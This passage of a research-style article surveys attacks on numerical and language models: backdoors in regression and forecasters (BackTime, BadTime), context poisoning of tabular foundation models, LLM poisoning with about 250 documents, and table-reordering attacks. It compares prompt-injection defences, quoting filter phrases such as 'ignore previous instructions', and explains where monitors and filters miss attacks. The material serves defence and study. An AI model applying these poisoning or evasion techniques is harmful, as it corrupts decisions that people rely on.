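*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) presents further attacks and defences for linear regression. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) introduced a black-box attack and a new defence, which they tested on 26 datasets. They concluded that the defence effectively mitigates the attacks they considered, but this does not show how well it would work against an adaptive attack.

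A more basic limit is that TRIM can keep a false record if the model fits it exactly. Suppose the house table also records which agent handled the sale, and the false record is the only one with agent code 99. Least squares can give that code its own weight of −$400,000, which fits the false record exactly and leaves the other weights unchanged. The model then values homes correctly unless someone enters code 99, which lowers the valuation by $400,000. Genuine sales never fit a line perfectly, but this record does, so TRIM will keep it if it is in the starting set. TRIM protects against attacks that raise the model's error in general, which Jagielski and colleagues tested, but not against a backdoor like this one.

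### Backdoors in tables and forecasters

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) studied such backdoors in *Tabdoor*, mainly in transformer networks for tabular data. Their triggers could use values within a column's normal range, which a range check wouldn't catch. The attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time with a negligible loss of accuracy on ordinary rows, and it also worked on XGBoost, a tree ensemble.

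A backdoor in a classifier ties a trigger to a wrong label, but a forecaster has no separate labels because it learns to predict the later part of a series from the earlier part. The attacker inserts the trigger into the historical data and puts the desired curve immediately after it. Any training example whose input ends between the two trains the model to predict that curve after the trigger.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, do this for forecasters that predict many series at once, such as the readings of all the traffic sensors in a region:

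1. The attacker chooses which series to control and draws the target curve.
2. The attacker trains an ordinary forecaster on the clean data and finds the times at which it predicts worst. In a preliminary test, backdoors planted at those times took hold more easily.
3. A small neural network generates a trigger for each chosen time from the readings just before it, taking account of how the series move together. A cap limits the size of the trigger, and a penalty encourages its ups and downs to cancel out.
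4. The attacker alternates between training a substitute forecaster on the poisoned data and adjusting the trigger generator so that the substitute's forecasts move closer to the target curve.

Step 4 is an approximate version of the nested problem from linear regression. Each trigger depends only on earlier readings, so the attacker can also compute one in time to insert it into a live feed.

In the main tests, the models read 12 steps and predicted the next 12. The attacker inserted a 4-step trigger followed by a 7-step target curve at 3 per cent of the time steps in 30 per cent of the series. Each insertion overwrote 11 steps, so if none overlapped, the attacker rewrote a third of the history of the chosen series, or about 10 per cent of all the values.

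On one set of traffic data, the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's target curve fell from 35.6 without an attack to 17.5 with one, across three forecasters. The error on clean inputs rose from 17.3 to 18.2, so the poisoned models matched the attacker's curve about as closely as they predicted ordinary traffic. Random triggers reduced the distance to 22.0, so most of the effect on this data came from planting any trigger at all rather than from designing it carefully. Over five datasets, the attack reduced the distance by between 44 and 84 per cent.

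#### From 12 steps to 720

A four-step trigger has little influence on a forecast that reaches hundreds of steps ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) spreads the trigger over several related series and inserts each piece at the delay where that series best predicts the target. Temperature, for instance, can affect electricity demand several hours later. The attacker starts with a copy of real readings that preceded a curve close to the desired one, then refines this trigger during training.

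They also poison two kinds of window. By default, 30 per cent are windows where the true future already resembled the target curve, and the rest are those where it differed most. If they used only one kind, the model could link the curve to the ordinary readings in those windows and learn less about the trigger.

BadTime's attacker has much more power than BackTime's, because the victim outsources training to the attacker. This attacker can change the training procedure as well as the data, and gives the few poisoned windows extra weight during training. By default, the attacker poisons 10 per cent of the windows, although Xiang and colleagues report that 1 per cent is enough. BadTime's results don't show what could happen to a utility that trains its own model on a tampered data feed, because that utility faces an attacker like BackTime's.

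Over 42 combinations of dataset and model, the average distance from the target was 0.288 with BadTime and 0.673 with BackTime, while BadTime raised the error on clean inputs by 0.7 per cent. For one forecaster, TimesNet, on electrical transformer data, the distances at different forecast lengths were:

| Steps predicted | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
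| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

At 720 steps, the longest forecast tested, BadTime still removes almost half the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target curve. But the claim that it extends the attackable horizon from 12 steps to 720 needs qualifying, because the target curve covers only the first 55 per cent of the forecast, or about 396 of the 720 steps.

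#### Can anyone find the backdoor?

Both groups ran the same two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random tampered item as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Lin and colleagues found values between 0.50 and 0.65 for BackTime. BackTime was easier to detect in Xiang and colleagues' test, with averages of 0.60 to 0.80 on three of the six datasets. One of those three also appears in the earlier paper, with values of only 0.53 and 0.54, so a backdoor's stealth evidently depends on the experimental setup.

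For BadTime, the average AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.63. When set to flag 5 per cent of clean windows, the detectors flagged at most 8 per cent of triggered ones. To check the detectors, Xiang and colleagues replaced the trigger with a crude shift of three standard deviations, and the AUC rose to between 0.63 and 1.00. The detectors therefore work on conspicuous changes, but neither was designed to look for backdoors.

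The victim can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on clean data. BadTime lost between 18 and 52 per cent of its effect when this training used 5 per cent of the original training data, and between 86 and 95 per cent when it used half. A victim with enough computing power to train on half the data might not have outsourced the training. The model forecasts clean data about equally well before and after the further training, so the victim can't use ordinary accuracy tests to check whether the backdoor is gone.

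### Poisoning without any training

A foundation model for tables receives labelled examples along with the rows it has to classify, and uses the examples to predict the missing labels without changing its parameters. A bank could give it a few thousand past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", followed by today's applicants. The labelled examples, called the context, serve as training data, so someone who can edit them can poison the model at prediction time.

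*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines how three such models use their examples. TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave roughly like a weighted vote among the labelled rows. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged its internal representations of the rows in each class and chose the class with the nearest average.

This suggests an attack on the labels. If the three rows most similar to an applicant have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first is marked "repaid", the vote for "repaid" is 0.7. Changing that one label reduces it to zero. Biloš and colleagues tested a general version called hub poisoning, which flips the labels of the rows that are closest, on average, to all the others. Over 24 datasets, it lowered accuracy from about 88 per cent by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2, 3.3 for TabICLv2 and 2.8 for Mitra.

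An ordinary neural network was trained from scratch on the same corrupted examples to test whether the weakness was specific to these models or came from the bad data. It lost substantially less accuracy than TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, but about as much as Mitra. With other corruptions, such as adding falsely labelled rows near the boundary between classes, it lost at least as much accuracy as the foundation models.

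Replacing each value with its rank in its column leaves the labels unchanged but caused larger losses. Ranking keeps the order of the values but removes the distances between them, so incomes of $20,000, $21,000 and $90,000 become 1, 2 and 3. TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points and TabICLv2 lost 10.1. Mitra lost only 0.4 because it already converts values in a similar way before using them.

These are average losses from untargeted attacks. An attacker targeting one applicant could focus on the few rows that matter most for that applicant and would probably need to change fewer labels, but this experiment didn't measure that. Poisoned context is easier to remove than poisoned training data, because once someone corrects the table, the next prediction is no longer affected. Defenders can also place adversarial examples in the context, a method known as in-context adversarial training.

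### A share of the data or a number of records?

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so an attacker who needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data would have needed more than 20 times as many documents for it.

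General damage to a regression depends on the percentage of records that are false. With ten times as many genuine house sales, spread over the same five sizes and prices, the single false record lowers the slope only to about $1,849 per square metre. The attacker would need ten false records to halve the slope, as one did in the smaller dataset. But the backdoor with agent code 99 needs only one false record however many genuine sales there are, because those sales contain no evidence about that code.

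The same reasoning may explain the result for language models, whose ordinary training text contains no examples of what follows a rare trigger phrase. If so, the difference depends more on whether the attack causes general damage or plants a backdoor than on whether the data is numbers or text. The forecasting experiments can't settle this because they report poison as a share of the data. A trigger made of ordinary-looking readings may also behave differently from a unique code, because similar readings in the clean data would keep training the model to predict something else. It's also unclear how far the result for language models extends to behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish.

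### Reading a sentence, reading a number

Anyone who opened one of those 250 documents would see that something was wrong with it. A reviewer can judge a suspicious sentence largely by reading it, but checking a record such as "Sold for $100,000" requires the deed, or at least the prices of similar homes nearby. Even then, a cheap sale between relatives would look much the same as a poisoned record.

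Tampering is even harder to spot in a time series. Lin and colleagues argue that people can't reliably judge whether a series has been altered, so they tested stealth with anomaly detectors instead of human reviewers. To recognise a four-step trigger in traffic data, a person would have to know how many cars had really passed the sensor. Searching for copies doesn't help much either. Someone who finds a strange phrase in one document can search for it in the others, but BackTime generates a different trigger for each insertion, and every value in it is an ordinary reading.

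Being able to read text gives defenders only a limited advantage here. Nobody reads all of the billions of documents in a language model's training data, and a plausible lie about a company is as hard to check as a house price. Language models can even pick up traits from number sequences that another model wrote, which contain no sentences to read.

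## Why do defences built for text protect numerical models poorly?

Developers defend language models against prompt injection by scanning incoming text for instructions, rewriting it, marking it as untrusted or training the model to ignore any instructions in it. These defences all depend on the attacker using words. Someone who attacks a numerical model changes values, and the altered series may contain nothing that a text filter can detect.

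### An attack in the last digits

Take the simple load model again, which adds 40 per cent of the last hour's change to the latest reading. Suppose the last five hourly readings, in megawatts, are

498.2, 501.7, 505.1, 507.4, 510.3

The forecast is 510.3 + 0.4 × 2.9 = 511.46. The utility starts a reserve generator only when the forecast exceeds 512, so the generator stays off. An attacker who wants it to run changes just the last digits of the two latest readings:

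498.2, 501.7, 505.1, 507.0, 510.9

The forecast is now 510.9 + 0.4 × 3.9 = 512.46, and the generator starts.

The forecaster takes in numbers, so the utility would have to write the series out as text before a text filter could process it. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) gives the settings of two such filters. One searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", "system override" and "perfect score". The altered series contains no letters at all. (The same filter also flags any two runs of dashes with something between them, so the ruled line in a plain-text table could set it off.)

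The other filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ))

N is the number of tokens, and P(tᵢ) is the probability that the language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Suppose each reading consists of three tokens, such as "510", "." and "3", with probabilities of 0.2, 1 and 0.1. The last digit gets 0.1 because the model assigns the same probability to all ten digits. The perplexity is then the cube root of 50, or about 3.7. The 9 in the altered reading also has a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity stays the same.

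The published filter flags text with a perplexity below 5 or above 100. It would flag both the clean series and the altered one, and lowering the minimum would let both through. A real language model would spread its probabilities less evenly over the digits, but those probabilities still wouldn't depend on the true load in that hour.

### Filters that look for instructions

Phrase filters are weak even against text. David C warns developers about them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers cope better with new wording. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes one called ProtectAI Guard, a small language model fine-tuned on prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts. It learns how attacks differ in wording from ordinary requests, but a clean row of readings and an altered one have no wording to compare.

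Classifiers also struggle with harmless software-generated text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that detectors at their default settings catch many injections in an agent's tool outputs but raise false alarms on a fifth of the benign ones. One detector, PIGuard, gives a score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password update. On an older benchmark, PIGuard catches nearly every injection at the same false-alarm rate. A bank that ran such a classifier over its loan records might therefore block many honest applicants and still fail to stop the dishonest ones.

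DataSentinel gives a language model a test instruction together with the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the text stops the model from following the instruction. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that a false claim containing no instruction doesn't interfere with this test, so the detector raises no alarm. An altered numerical reading wouldn't interfere with it either.

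DataFilter removes injections instead of rejecting the whole input. Wang and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of inputs and cleaned outputs. The filter receives the user's request along with the untrusted data, so it can delete instructions unrelated to the request and keep harmless ones. Across several benchmarks, it cut the attack success rate from more than 40 per cent to about 2 per cent and made the protected models only about 1 per cent less useful. The tests did not include attacks that use optimisation to find the wording.

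Even a perfect DataFilter would return the altered grid readings unchanged, because they contain no instructions to delete. A filter that rewrites its input might also miscopy a digit. The closest equivalent for numerical data is anomaly detection, which compares a record with other records or with an independent source. But crafted records are hard to find this way, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly.

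### Perplexity filters in Google's tests

Perplexity filters have had some success against text attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tested one against Beam Search, an attack that adds unreadable tokens to an email. The filter caught 75 per cent of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro with false alarms on 1 per cent of benign emails. Scoring the text in windows of 20 tokens worked better, catching 81 per cent with no false alarms and about 90 per cent with false alarms on 0.5 per cent of benign emails.

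The perplexity filter did badly against attacks that produce readable sentences. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, the researchers let it wrongly flag 1 per cent of benign text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms. They measured false alarms on emails, so the rate for these other kinds of text is unknown. A list of account numbers could well cause false alarms too.

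The perplexity filter works against Beam Search because a search for effective tokens often produces gibberish. When an attacker makes small changes to numerical inputs, the resulting values are still ordinary. A defender could replace the filter's language model with a statistical model of which values normally occur together. That would be a form of anomaly detection, and it would need data about loans or grids, which a perplexity filter doesn't use.

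### Paraphrasing and random changes

A paraphrasing defence has another language model reword untrusted text before the main model receives it. This can break attacks that depend on exact tokens. Paraphrasing was only marginally successful in Google's tests on Gemini 2.0, perhaps because an instruction can still work after it is reworded. It didn't lower the quality of email summaries, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that it could for text with many details.

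A row of data consists entirely of details, so a paraphraser must either copy 510.9, which preserves the attack, or change it, which corrupts the data. Rounding is probably the closest numerical equivalent to paraphrasing, since it discards small differences and keeps the general size. But an attacker can push a value across a rounding boundary. The two latest clean readings round to 507 and 510, which gives a forecast of 511.2. The altered readings round to 507 and 511, which gives 512.6, so the generator still starts.

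SmoothLLM instead changes the prompt at random. The version tested in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) makes six copies of a prompt and changes 10 per cent of the characters in each. The language model answers all six, and a majority vote decides whether the final response is a refusal or an answer. The idea is that a few changes will stop an optimised string from working but leave an ordinary request understandable.

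Character changes affect numbers differently from text, because a digit's effect on the value depends on its position. The five readings contain 20 digits, so changing 10 per cent would alter two in each copy. If the first digit of 510.9 became a 9, the reading would rise by 400 MW and the forecast by 560 MW. The vote doesn't work for a forecaster either, because its output is never a refusal.

Vassilev and colleagues trace SmoothLLM, a defence for text models, back to randomised smoothing, which researchers had developed for classifiers with numerical inputs. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input values, so a defender can keep every change small.

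### Marking text and ranking instructions

Spotlighting marks untrusted text to help the language model tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Its inventors reported, according to Breitinger and colleagues, that it cut attack success from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent, but they acknowledged that an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. But in the later paper *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), marking the boundaries of the untrusted text reduced the success of one strong attack on the model gpt-oss-120b only from 26.5 to 23.3 per cent.

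Google's version inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email. The researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack. They therefore expect it to do little against injections in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can be a whole word.

Developers can also train a model to prioritise some instructions over others, such as the user's over those in a web page. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reduces the risk without eliminating it, and notes that researchers have tested it mainly on models working alone, not on deployed agents.

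A simpler method is to put a warning or an example of an injection in the prompt, but its effect depends heavily on where it is placed. One attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time with no defence, 89.6 per cent with a pair of examples in the system instructions, and 19.8 per cent with a single example after the retrieved email. However, examples placed after the email also worsened the model's answers to harmless requests.

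All of these methods assume that part of the input should direct the model and the rest should only inform it, but a credit scorer's input contains no instructions to protect. Marking the income column as untrusted data would change nothing, because the scorer already treats income as data, which is why an applicant can exploit it by inflating the figure. If the scorer ignored every column that an applicant supplies, it would lose much of the information it needs. Training can still help a numerical model, but only if it changes how much the values affect the score, as adversarial training attempts to do.

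### Limits on what a model may do

Some developers accept that injections will sometimes work and restrict what a hijacked model can do. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, records the source of each value and checks that source whenever the model calls a tool. A policy might allow a payment only if the recipient and amount both come from trusted records.

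*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and six other defences on 90 tasks for software agents. The attackers tried to corrupt the task in progress, for example by inflating a refund that the agent had to pay anyway. Averaged over five language models, attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time with no defence and 1.3 per cent with CaMeL. But when there was no attack, the agents completed only 13.3 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 95.3 per cent without it. The researchers wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, and less restrictive policies might let the agents complete more tasks but block fewer attacks.

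Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with rules written by a language model, hardly helped. Attacks still succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time, because an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. A check that Google tested has a similar weakness. A separate model receives the user's request and the proposed action, but not the retrieved text, and judges whether the action makes sense. This was the strongest defence in Google's tests and easily catches an agent that sends an email when the user asked for a summary, but the researchers caution that it may miss an attack whose goal is close to the user's own.

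An attack on a credit scorer is an extreme case of this, because the output is always the kind the bank asked for. Returning a false score of 0.19 is as plausible an action as returning a true one. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, notes that Debenedetti and colleagues themselves place attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" outside the scope of such defences. Falsifying an income figure is an attack of this kind, because the figure passes from the form to the scorer by the same route whether it is true or false.

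If a developer uses a strict format that lets an agent receive only a number from a web page, an attacker has no room to write an instruction. The same format doesn't protect a numerical model, because it still accepts any crafted number in the permitted range.

### Refusals and written reasoning

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests or ignore injected ones. For Gemini 2.5, Google's researchers generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with responses that carried out the user's original task, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. In one published example, the trained model warns the user about the attack.

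A credit scorer can't refuse an input or warn anyone, because its only output is a number. The bank can partly make up for this by sending applications with borderline scores to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. This kind of review can catch an attack that leaves the model unsure, but an attacker with a larger budget can aim for a confident wrong answer.

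Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can monitor it for signs of an injected goal. Monitoring works less well when the attacker supplies a false fact instead of an order. Zhang and colleagues had a language model examine the records of two agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. In the runs where the agents resisted an attack on their objective, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly identified manipulation 69.2 per cent of the time and GLM-5 37.5 per cent. Both identified it least often when the planted text misstated the current situation or the meaning of a value.

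Most numerical models don't produce written reasoning that can be monitored. For a linear scorer, an analyst can instead list how much each column contributed to the result. In the five-column loan example, the attack changed each contribution by 0.03 to 0.08. Without the original row for comparison, the analyst would have no reason to find any of the contributions odd.

### The defences side by side

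| Text defence | What it depends on | Nearest numerical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase filters, classifiers, DataFilter | Wording that resembles an order | Anomaly detection and feasibility checks |
| Perplexity filter | Tokens that are unlikely in ordinary text | A statistical model of which values occur together |
| Paraphrasing | An attack that needs exact wording | Rounding |
| Random character changes | An attack that fails after small edits | Randomised smoothing |
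| Marking text, ranking instructions | A separation between orders and information | Adversarial training, or different treatment for columns from different sources |
| Limits on tools and data flow | An action or source that the policy forbids | Limits on automatic decisions |
| Refusal training | A request that the model can recognise and decline | Referral of doubtful cases to a person |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Reasoning that reveals the injected goal | Inspection of each column's contribution |

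### How good is the evidence?

No published study appears to have tested prompt-injection defences against numerical perturbations, so the argument above is based on how the defences work. It is strongest for phrase filters, which have no phrases to match in data without words. It is weaker for a large language model used as a detector, which might notice that a monthly payment doesn't fit the loan amount. However, the model would then be checking the data for consistency rather than looking for instructions.

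Zhang and colleagues made the closest measurements. They varied the kind of false belief that a planted text encourages, while keeping the task and the harmful result the same. In one case, the order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer can either tell the agent to pay the larger sum or claim that the $899.99 shown leaves out a $175 repair allowance. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without a defence and with one that detects and removes injections.

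| What the planted text targets | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's objective | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| The actions available | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| The meaning of an observed value | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| The current state of affairs | 18.6 | 12.1 |

The defence prevented about five in six of the attacks on the agent's objective that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about a quarter of those on the meaning of a value and a third of those on the current state. In the two models examined more closely, it completely removed 78 to 85 per cent of the texts that targeted the objective, but only 26 to 34 per cent of those that misstated a value or the current state. All these attacks were written in English and included an argument for a particular result. The defence would probably do even worse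 against a changed digit, which contains no such argument.

Schlichtkrull argues more broadly that false information can subvert an agent as effectively as an order can. He tested 19 language models on 60 scenarios in which an agent had to decide whether to pass a misleading document on to the user. The models passed on between 61.7 and 98.3 per cent of the documents. When the agent also had a fact-check and a warning about the source, the range fell to between 0 and 31.7 per cent. The improvement came from outside evidence about the claim and its author, which a lender also needs to judge a stated income.

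Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied attacks closer to evasion, using synonyms, typing errors and optimised strings of words to lower the confidence figure a language model reports with its answer. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30 per cent, and common text defences were largely ineffective or made matters worse. The attacker targets a number and doesn't need to give the model an instruction, but the input is still text and the models tested, including GPT-3.5, are old.

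False information doesn't always work against language models, either. Breitinger and colleagues mention an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. A language model can discount a dubious claim, but a standard credit scorer applies the same weights to an income figure regardless of who supplied it.

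### What carries over

Some protections, such as limiting privileges, are useful for both kinds of model because they don't depend on recognising an attack. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads email from strangers would then lose access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use. A bank can similarly let a credit scorer approve small loans automatically and require a person to approve large ones. The scorer is still as easy to mislead, but each mistake costs less, and some attacks may no longer be worth the effort. A fraudster could still submit many small applications, so the bank would also need to limit the total.

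Recording where data comes from also helps. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it for training data, along with checks that nobody has altered the data since. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent should accept an important value, such as a refund amount, only from a source with the authority to set it.

In the five-column scorer, the applicant raised the log-odds by 0.26 by moving every input by 0.1, when 0.20 was enough for approval. Suppose the lender takes the two columns with the largest weights, 0.8 and −0.6, from a credit bureau instead of the application form. The applicant can then change only the other three and add at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.12, so the attack fails. But the source has to be accurate as well as authorised. Weckert's phones were real and reported their real speed, so a record of where the data came from would not have exposed the false traffic jam.

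Query limits make it harder to search for an attack. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, the most query-efficient of Google's three automated attacks generally needed fewer than a few thousand queries, and the other two usually needed more. The researchers estimated that a highly successful injection cost less than $10. The evolutionary search against tabular models needed about 10,000 queries per run. A lender that allows each applicant three attempts a year and returns only a yes or no would make such a search impractical. Vassilev and colleagues list similar restrictions for language models, including less detailed outputs, but warn that they can hinder legitimate users. Limits don't stop someone who has a copy of the model or a good substitute, and a person can write a simple injection without any queries. Logging also helps, since a run of failed tool calls or nearly identical loan applications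 may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

Defenders of both kinds of model also need to test against adaptive attacks. Published text defences have often failed such tests, and so have many defences for numerical inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that defeated 13 defences against evasion and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks designed for the undefended model in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. The non-adaptive attacks worked better in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences make it harder to search for an attack without making the model any safer, so testers should try both kinds. For a tabular model, the adaptive attack must also respect the feasibility constraints.

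## What happens when a language model reads the numbers?

Many companies now give spreadsheets and sensor data to language models, either by pasting them into a prompt or by letting an agent open the files. An attacker who can edit those files can change the values, as in an evasion attack, or add text that the model may follow as an instruction.

### How numbers become tokens

The simplest way to forecast with a language model is to write the series out as text. Software turns the readings into a string such as "507.4, 510.3,", prompts the model to continue it, and converts the resulting digits back into numbers. LLMTime does this with general-purpose models such as GPT-4. In the simple load model, 510.9 is a slightly larger input than 510.3. A language model receives a different token for the last digit, and has to learn from its training text that 9 is more than 3.

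To give a language model a table, software usually writes out the header and then each row, with a separator such as a vertical bar between cells. A loan table might begin "income | debt | purpose" and continue "38,000 | 9,500 | car repair". The user's question goes into the same sequence of tokens. An applicant could therefore understate the debt, write an instruction to the model in the purpose column, or both.

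Some forecasting models that researchers call large language models are open only to the first of these. TimeGPT was trained from scratch on time series, so it never learned to follow written instructions and is closer to the foundation models discussed earlier. Time-LLM is a hybrid that converts the series into a form an existing language model can process and puts a written description of the task before the converted series.

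### Changing each reading by 2 per cent

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked all three systems. Their attacker has only black-box access and can't see the training data or future values. The forecaster reads 96 values and predicts the next 48, and the attacker may change each input value by up to 2 per cent of the dataset's mean. The attacker tries to push the forecast towards a random series with the same average and spread as the input, so that a forecast with a daily rhythm loses that rhythm.

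Without the parameters, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries:

1. Query the forecaster with the clean series and measure the distance L₀ between its forecast and the target.
2. Add a small random change θ to the series, query again and measure the new distance L₁.
3. For each reading i, estimate the gradient as gᵢ = (L₁ − L₀) / θᵢ.
4. Move every reading by the full allowance in the direction that should reduce the distance.

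(As printed, the formula for step 4 adds the sign of the gradient, which would increase the distance. It presumably needs a minus sign.)

In the simple load model, readings of 500 and 510 MW give a forecast of 514 MW, which is 26 MW below the attacker's target of 540 MW. The attacker tries lowering the first reading by 1 MW and raising the second by 1 MW. This raises the forecast to 515.8 MW and cuts the distance to 24.2 MW, so the attacker moves both readings further in the same directions. At the limit of 10 MW per reading, they become 490 and 520 MW, and the forecast rises to 532 MW.

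With 96 readings, this estimate is very rough. L₁ − L₀ is a single number shared by all of them, so the attacker learns from one trial only whether a random pattern of ups and downs works better than its mirror image. Averaging over many trials would improve the estimate, but each trial requires another query.

The attack still did a lot of damage in some cases. The table gives the mean squared error on Istanbul road traffic. The random noise was the same size as the attack.

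| Forecaster | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 |
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 0.837 | 0.882 | 0.955 |
| LLMTime with LLaMa 2 | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.994 |
| Time-LLM | 0.995 | 1.123 | 1.161 |
| TimeGPT | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 |
| iTransformer | 1.081 | 1.103 | 1.097 |
| TimesNet | 1.095 | 1.103 | 1.155 |

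GPT-4's error rose by 76 per cent under attack and by 10 per cent under noise. Traffic was its worst case, while on one set of electrical transformer data its error rose only from 0.071 to 0.083. TimeGPT's error barely changed on traffic but more than doubled on exchange rates, from 0.256 to 0.578.

Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet, two smaller networks trained on each dataset. On traffic data, GPT-4 and Mistral fit that conclusion much better than the other language models. Even under attack, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa 2 forecast traffic more accurately than either smaller network did with clean data. Liu and colleagues also report that the attack did more harm than noise in every combination of model and dataset, but when measured by squared error, noise did more harm in four of the 40 combinations.

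These language models are several generations old, and later work hasn't necessarily used newer ones. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to detect such attacks on TimeGPT, Time-LLM and TimesFM, none of which is a current chat model. The results for GPT-4 are therefore weak evidence about a 2026 model. A current model with access to tools may also write a forecasting program instead of continuing a string of digits, and the attacker would then have to distort that program's forecast.

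### The same table in a different order

An attacker may not need to change any values. In *The Power of Order* (May 2026), Dong, Chen and colleagues rearranged the rows and columns of tables, keeping the header at the top and every value under its own heading. They left out questions whose answers depend on the order, such as what the last row contains, so the correct answers stayed the same.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer. On the WTQ benchmark, reversing the columns cut Gemini 2.5's score from 0.88 to 0.72 and GPT-4o's from 0.95 to 0.82. Reversing the rows lowered scores less, perhaps because moving a row leaves its text intact, while moving a column changes the text of every row. Randomly shuffling both once lowered Gemini 2.5's score to 0.68, so an ordinary export with its columns in an unusual order could cause errors without any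 attacker. The judge was also Gemini 2.5, but it was not given the table, and any bias towards its own answers should have applied both before and after the shuffle.

A deliberate search finds row and column orders that lower a model's score more than a random shuffle does. Even a table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible arrangements, too many to try one by one. When Dong and colleagues have access to a model's parameters, they use gradients to guide the search. They temporarily let a row be, say, 70 per cent in third place and 30 per cent in fifth, and adjust these fractions to make the correct answer less likely. A penalty pushes the fractions towards 0 or 1, and a matching algorithm then picks the nearest real arrangement. On WTQ, a random shuffle lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.46 to 0.31, and the gradient search lowered it to 0.22. For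 closed models, an evolutionary search with 30 queries per question lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 to 0.60 and that of GPT-4o to 0.63.

In one example, the Llama model had to say which sports competition had the highest average attendance. It answered correctly from the original table. When given the rearranged table, it copied it out with garbled figures, turning 550,262 into 1550.262, and never gave the right answer. As it wrote, the network gave the cell with the correct name less than a quarter of the weight, called attention, that it had given that cell in the original table.

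A perturbation budget based on values wouldn't restrict this attack, and every row would pass a feasibility check. A conventional credit scorer isn't exposed to it, because the bank's software always puts income in the same position. An operator could similarly sort the rows and columns into a fixed order before a language model reads them. The attacker then couldn't choose the order, although the fixed order might be bad for some questions.

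### Models that analyse files with code

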